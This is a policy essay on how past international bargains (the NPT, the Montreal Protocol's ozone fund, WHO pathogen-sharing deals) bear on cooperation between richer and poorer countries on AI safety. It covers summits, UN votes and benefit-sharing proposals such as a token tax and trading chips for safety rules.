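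The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires countries without nuclear weapons never to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, it promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

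Many poorer members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty think they got less than it promised. Exporting countries tightened their controls after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The nuclear powers also still have thousands of warheads. Yet in 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, so an agreement can evidently survive decades of resentment over a broken promise.

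The promised technology also risked spreading weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Offering a technology with both peaceful and military uses as a reward for cooperation can therefore weaken the agreement it is meant to support.

### The ozone fund

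Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Rich countries had caused most of the damage when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. But China and India planned to make many more refrigerators, and could have undone much of the progress by using CFCs in them.

The protocol asked developing countries to give up these chemicals too, but gave them an extra ten years. China and India wanted money as well. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover the additional cost of switching to substitutes. It started with $160 million for three years, and would receive another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in spending, and developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs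 it.

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the main ozone-depleting substances. But in 2018 scientists discovered that emissions of one banned chemical had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

### Fairness, pressure and self-interest

These treaties may owe as much to pressure and self-interest as to fairness. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, South Korea gave up plans to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium after the United States threatened their alliance. Many countries also had a selfish reason to join, because they didn't want their neighbours to have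 nuclear weapons.

The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. The treaty also suited rich countries. A US government study found that reducing CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country reduced them.

Pressure may be necessary because each state may prefer to let the others bear the cost, and no world government can make it contribute (Barrett, 1999). Trade restrictions can change that preference, but only if enough countries take part. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that tying trade to a shared goal at best makes each country want to do what the others do. A country loses by staying out if most big markets have joined, but it loses little if few have.

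Even under trade pressure, a poor country may still need payment to join an agreement. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs it 10, that it gains 4 from a healthier ozone layer, and that it would lose 3 in trade by staying out. It then needs a payment of at least 3 to join, compared with at least 6 without the trade restrictions. China and India held out until they were offered money, which suggests that the other incentives weren't enough for them.

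A wider income gap could make both tools stronger, because rich countries would have more money to offer and access to their markets would be worth more. If the poor country in the example demanded 10 instead of 3 because it thought that was fair, a rich country that gained 50 from the poor country's participation would still profit by paying. But rich countries may be unwilling to pay even when they can. The United States closed USAID in 2025 by political choice, although it is one of the world's richest countries.

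### Indonesia's bird-flu samples

For decades, countries sent influenza samples to laboratories working with WHO, which used them to track new strains and help companies prepare vaccines. These countries had no guarantee of getting any vaccine in return. By early 2007, dozens of Indonesians had died of H5N1 bird flu. Indonesia stopped sending samples after its government learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians would not be able to afford.

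This is a clear case of a country withholding help against a global danger because it expected an unequal share of the benefits. Indonesia's economy grew by about 6% that year, so the country wasn't getting poorer. However, it objected to a specific, visible injustice, not to its income gap with Australia.

The refusal made it harder to tell whether the virus was becoming better at spreading between people. H5N1 didn't cause a pandemic, so the delay did no known large-scale harm. The dispute led to WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under its contracts, vaccine makers that receive samples must, during a pandemic, reserve part of their production for WHO, as donations or at affordable prices. The companies also help pay for laboratories and disease monitoring.

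The framework came too late for the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, when rich countries had ordered most of the vaccine in advance, and it has not yet been tested in a pandemic.

### The Pandemic Agreement

*Africa's Critical Role in Shaping and Implementing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS Annex* (Evaborhene, 2026) describes how African countries shared samples and genetic sequences quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic but waited a long time for vaccines, tests and treatments. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, when few Africans had received a vaccine, and other countries responded by banning flights from the region. Unequal treatment didn't stop African countries from sharing during the emergency, but it has strongly affected the negotiations since.

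WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It calls for countries to share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences promptly. In return, participating manufacturers will make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and medicines available to WHO as they produce them, at least half as donations and the rest at affordable prices. If companies made 10 billion doses of a vaccine, WHO would get about 2 billion, including at least 1 billion free, according to *Implementation of the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. The Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) notes that a fixed share of production was one of developing countries' main requests.

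The agreement is not yet in force because governments still haven't finished the annex that sets out the details of this exchange. They must adopt the annex before they can sign the agreement, and 60 of them must then ratify it (CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). They missed their May 2026 deadline and extended it by a year. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a deal, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Further rounds are due in January, February and March, and Congo is meanwhile fighting its Ebola outbreak without the new system.

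*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. The African countries want each country or region to keep control of its samples and raw data, and want users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Both proposals include binding contracts, but the EU and other industrialised countries don't want full obligations to apply to every researcher from the start. They argue that this could slow research, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

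Developing countries want to know in advance what they will get. Indonesia, speaking for a group of them in September, said there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The disagreement is about trust as well as money. The parties have already agreed on the 20% share, but poorer countries remember Covid-19 and don't want to rely on goodwill to receive it.

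Poorer countries may have less bargaining power than they hope. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that withholding samples gives them little reliable leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. Covid-19 supports this argument, since companies began designing vaccines in January 2020 from a genetic sequence scientists had posted online, before they had a sample of the virus. Pakistan replied in November, on behalf of its region, that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as getting it quickly, lawfully and traceably (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A country that is slow to report the first cases can also delay the global response by weeks, even if companies eventually get the sequence from someone else.

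Love proposes that governments enforce benefit sharing when they authorise and buy pandemic products, since manufacturers need their approval. Nobody would then have to prove which sample a company used. But the proposal would depend heavily on the governments of the largest and richest markets, and the United States stopped taking part in the negotiations in January 2025.

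## Cooperation on AI safety between richer and poorer countries

Governments may need much less help from poor countries to make AI safe than to stop a pandemic, because only a few countries can build the most capable AI models, while any country can let a virus spread.

### Whose cooperation matters

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers. An agreement between them to test every frontier model and stop training any that proved dangerous would cover nearly all of today's leading developers, even if poorer countries such as Malawi did not sign. The bottlenecks in chip production are also mostly in rich places. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that the United States needed help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict chip exports to China.

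Developers might escape strict rules by moving to a country with lax ones. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI on rented American chips. But few poor countries could host a frontier project. The largest new AI data centres use about a gigawatt of electricity, which is more than 40% of Kenya's peak demand. The more likely hosts are rich Gulf states and middle-income countries such as Malaysia and India, and they depend on chips that the United States can withhold. In July 2025, after American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exporting American AI chips.

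As training costs fall, AI safety could come to depend on many more countries. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years. Dozens of governments and many private groups could then afford one. A deal between the United States and China might delay the first dangerous model, but it could not control all the later ones. But by then, the leading developers would probably have stronger AI to help defend against them.

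Some poor countries supply materials for chips. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, mines roughly 40% of the world's tantalum. Refusing to sell it would be a weak bargaining tool, because electronics makers need only small quantities, which they can stockpile, while the exporter would lose income immediately. Withholding tantalum might also slow AI development without making AI safer.

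Open-weight models give poor countries a larger role in AI safety. Users can often retrain these models to remove their safeguards, so someone could prepare an attack in any country. Police and regulators everywhere would then have to help prevent one, and many are badly equipped to do so. At a UN meeting in Geneva, Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. But a handful of developers, mostly in the United States and China, decide whether to release powerful open-weight models. Their decision matters more than any later policing because nobody can recall a model after its release.

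Poor countries also have most of the votes in the UN General Assembly. Its resolutions do not bind the United States or China, but they can set up institutions and make rules seem legitimate. Perceived legitimacy may matter when governments have to enforce rules that others wrote. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the global South, took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

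For now, then, safety in building frontier AI depends on a few governments, while safety in using it depends on many more.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, though Britain had not invited most poor countries. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed a statement about setting thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. China attended but did not sign it.

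The consensus broke down in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. The British government, by contrast, complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

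India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration. The total later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Millennium Post's *AI for All* lists Ethiopia, Rwanda, Senegal and Tanzania among the signatories and reports that about 118 countries attended. Some 30 of them therefore did not sign at first, but that does not mean they objected to the text.

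Only one of the declaration's seven "pillars", secure and trusted AI, is mainly about safety. The others include economic growth, science, training and wider access to AI resources. MeriTalk, an American news site, described the declaration's approach to safety as voluntary. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) called the meeting a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

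Developing countries were only partly responsible for that shift. It was already clear in Paris, a year before a developing country hosted a summit, and the American government had openly argued for it. India's interest in development and America's dislike of regulation then both favored this shift. The United States signed the declaration in New Delhi after refusing to sign in Paris, probably in part because the new declaration required so little of it.

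### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly agreed without a vote in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. It called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to UN efforts to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the appointments. America's European allies voted in favour, as did Russia, China and many developing countries, according to Newsday.

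| UN decision | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointing the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 (Paraguay, United States) | 2 (Tunisia, Ukraine) |
| Russian draft on AI governance, committee vote, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

Ukraine abstained because it suspected the expert nominated by Russia of a conflict of interest. It still supported the panel itself.

The second vote, on a Russian draft that would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI for development, is harder to interpret. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, gives 42 abstentions rather than 47, and says the full Assembly will consider the text in December. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, while Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to procedure (EconoTimes'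 *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed the substance. These arguments are about who should lead the discussion, so a country's vote on the draft reveals little about its views on safety.

Zambia's abstention better illustrates the problems poor countries face. Its delegation explained that nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. A government that cares about AI safety may lack the money to send experts to Geneva.

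The first Dialogue took place there on 6 and 7 July 2026, with sessions on AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safety and human rights. Costa Rica's science minister co-chaired the safety discussion. Lacina Koné, who heads the African alliance Smart Africa, stressed development instead, saying that people want better jobs, health, education and public services, not better AI.

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN treats the spread of AI as inevitable and mainly asks how more countries can take part. That is a fair description of much of the UN's work, but its scientific panel has also addressed catastrophic risk. In its July report, published by the United Nations, the panel warned that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing risk, that this could lead to catastrophic outcomes,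 and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. The panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, said the risks to "our species" were too high (United Nations, 2026). The panel's work suggests that a body with many members from developing countries can discuss both extinction and unequal access.

### Who has been the obstacle?

The leading powers have resisted international agreements on AI safety more often than poor countries have. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit declaration and opposed the UN panel, and China did not sign the Seoul statement. No poor country has blocked a safety agreement because it felt cheated of AI's benefits, in the way that Indonesia withheld influenza samples over access to vaccines.

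Poor countries did not have to give up anything under these texts, and signing a non-binding declaration is weak evidence that a government would accept a rule that required it to, such as a ban on the most powerful open-weight models. India has been less cooperative when an AI rule might affect its own weapons. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to request a report on autonomous weapons, with India, Mali, Russia and Belarus voting against.

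The change of government in 2025 probably explains the American objections better than the size of the American lead in AI does. American companies already led the world in March 2024, when the United States sponsored a UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that passed without a vote. Still, a country that is far ahead may see less reason to accept common rules, so divergence could harm cooperation in this way too.

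### China's proposals and the talks with Washington

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based there. China presented it as a way to help developing countries share in AI and to coordinate rules. Three days earlier, the White House had promised in a new AI plan to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In October 2026 China followed with its "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation with developing countries, according to Mills.

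These offers give poor countries another potential source of technology and a second great power to bargain with. The offers could also split AI governance into rival blocs, leaving safety rules that don't bind the leading developers on either side. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the rivalry between the United States and China already significantly influences how AI's benefits spread.

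The United States and China have also talked directly. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

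US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but the talks produced no known limit on what models either country may train, a gap that poor countries did not cause. The two powers distrust each other, so each would need a way to check that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model.

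### What developing countries ask for

Developing countries hold different positions. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, asked for frameworks that guarantee those countries' fair inclusion in shaping AI governance. China urged the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Mexico voted for Russia's draft in November but called for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

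The fullest recent statement of priorities is Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries. The paper gives the author's own views rather than those of its member governments. It asks the panel to study three subjects:

- AI's economic and social effects, including how much value AI companies extract from developing countries' data and whether gains come from replacing workers.
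- Access to AI, especially frontier models, and ways to share the benefits.
- The many overlapping forums on AI governance, which have often pushed developing countries' priorities aside.

Danish wants guardrails and calls for AI that is "safe, affordable and trustworthy for all", but the paper does not discuss biological weapons or losing control of AI. Its emphasis clearly differs from Bletchley's, though this is not a refusal to cooperate. A government that expects AI to take jobs within five years has good reason to raise job losses first, particularly if it has no frontier developer to regulate.

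Funding AI evaluations and incident reporting in developing countries would serve both development and safety. Inspectors who can test a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice in Swahili, for example, could also learn to report dangerous behaviour. Speakers in Geneva noted that developing countries need help with this work. Money for data centres, by contrast, might do little for safety.

### How benefit sharing could buy cooperation

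Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as an effort to speed up international access to AI's benefits. It could support economic growth, give poorer countries more control over their technology, or advance the interests of leading states, for instance by rewarding other countries for following safety standards. Governments or companies could share the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, or money. The table compares four versions.

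| Proposal | Who pays | What they share | What they ask in return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A share of AI profits | AI companies, or governments that tax them | Money | Possibly that a country stays out of the race to build frontier AI |
| Global Fund on AI | Donors, perhaps including technology companies | Skills, data and computing power | No stated safety condition |
| Token tax | AI companies, which may pass the cost on to users | Tax revenue | Nothing |
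| Chips for safety rules | The buyer, or a richer government that subsidises it | Chips or cloud computing | Security, monitoring and limits on dangerous training |

A country that receives a share of AI profits can spend the money on clinics as easily as on AI. Profit sharing can also make racing to build advanced AI less attractive. Suppose a country that is behind has a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100 if it races, at a cost of 10. Its expected gain from racing is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so a guaranteed payment of 15 would persuade it to stay out. If the leader also shares technology that raises the country's chance of winning to 30%, the expected gain rises to 20 and a payment of 15 is no longer enough. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition with a similar result, in which sharing technology can make a race worse.

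The promise must also be credible. If the country in the example thinks it has only a 60% chance of being paid, the offer is worth 9 and the country races. (The numbers are invented and leave out the harm a race might do to everyone.) Few poor countries could enter such a race today, so these payments make most sense for middle-income countries with strong technology industries. Companies and their shareholders would probably resist them. The objection about misuse is weak here because cash does not directly spread dangerous abilities, although a government could use it to buy them.

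In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Guterres, *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*). He separately urged countries to make progress on common safety measures, but did not make the money conditional on them. In July he promised further proposals for helping countries manage AI and share in its benefits, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

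The fund would amount to less than 50 cents per person in developing countries. Even if half of it were spent on chips, at $50,000 each including servers and networking, that would buy only 30,000 chips, while the biggest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands. That many chips, spread over many countries, could not produce a new frontier developer, so the added danger would be small. Some people would use the chips to run open-weight models for harmful purposes, but they can already rent computing power elsewhere.

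McNeil objects that if technology companies contribute computing power, models and training instead of cash, the fund could leave poor countries more dependent on those companies. Cheap access is still useful to a hospital that would otherwise have none, but a country whose public services rely on one supplier would find it harder to enforce safety rules against that supplier.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax, which would tax AI where people use it rather than where companies run it. If a user in Argentina bought $1 of tokens and the tax was 10%, the AI company would owe Argentina's government 10 cents. Cloud providers would check the company's token count against their own records. If that failed, tax officials would charge a standard rate for the type of model or, as a last resort, inspect how the model generated its answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two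 methods have unsolved technical problems.

Poor countries might collect little from the tax. Many people there use free versions of chatbots, so they make no payment that could be taxed. The proposal also exempts purchases by businesses, so it would probably not cover a foreign AI agent that a local accounting firm uses to serve its clients. The United States could retaliate, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries form regional coalitions, which would be harder to intimidate than a single small state.

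A token tax would not spread AI capability, so it avoids the usual objection about misuse. But it could reduce safety by encouraging users to switch to open-weight models, because companies that run these models on their own machines would be hard to tax. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer usually can't detect a suspicious user and cut off access, the way it could with a hosted model.

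**Exchanging chips for safety rules** is the closest of the four to the nuclear bargain. Dennis and colleagues mention a proposal modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. A country would get advanced chips or cloud computing if it agreed to safety standards and helped keep high-risk models from countries outside the agreement. Suppliers might ask it to register large data centres, report big training runs and let inspectors visit.

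The United States briefly tried something similar. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could import. Buyers that met security requirements would have been allowed to import more, but they would still have paid full price. The Trump administration cancelled the rule that May, before most of it took effect, so nobody knows how many countries would have complied.

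Misuse is the most serious objection to this proposal. A government could use the chips for surveillance or cyberattacks, and thieves could steal a model from a badly protected data centre. Cloud computing is safer than handing over chips because the provider can monitor its use and withdraw it. But it is less attractive to the recipient, since the provider could also cut it off in a trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing can become a tool of coercion, and that a country that has planned around a benefit may end up worse off if it suddenly loses it.

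Sharing some kinds of AI would reduce misuse rather than spread it. AI that finds weaknesses in computer networks before criminals do, or spots an outbreak in public health data, protects the country that shares it as well as the one that receives it. Dennis and colleagues compare this with the United States sharing space surveillance data, even with China, to prevent satellite collisions. They recommend starting with low-risk help, such as internet connections and AI applications for health or farming, while governments negotiate over anything more powerful.

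Richer countries can secure cooperation by offering chips only if the recipient can't get them elsewhere without conditions. If the United States demands inspections and China doesn't, a government that dislikes inspections can buy Chinese chips, even if they are somewhat worse. Strict conditions for poorer countries would therefore work much better if the United States and China agreed on them first.
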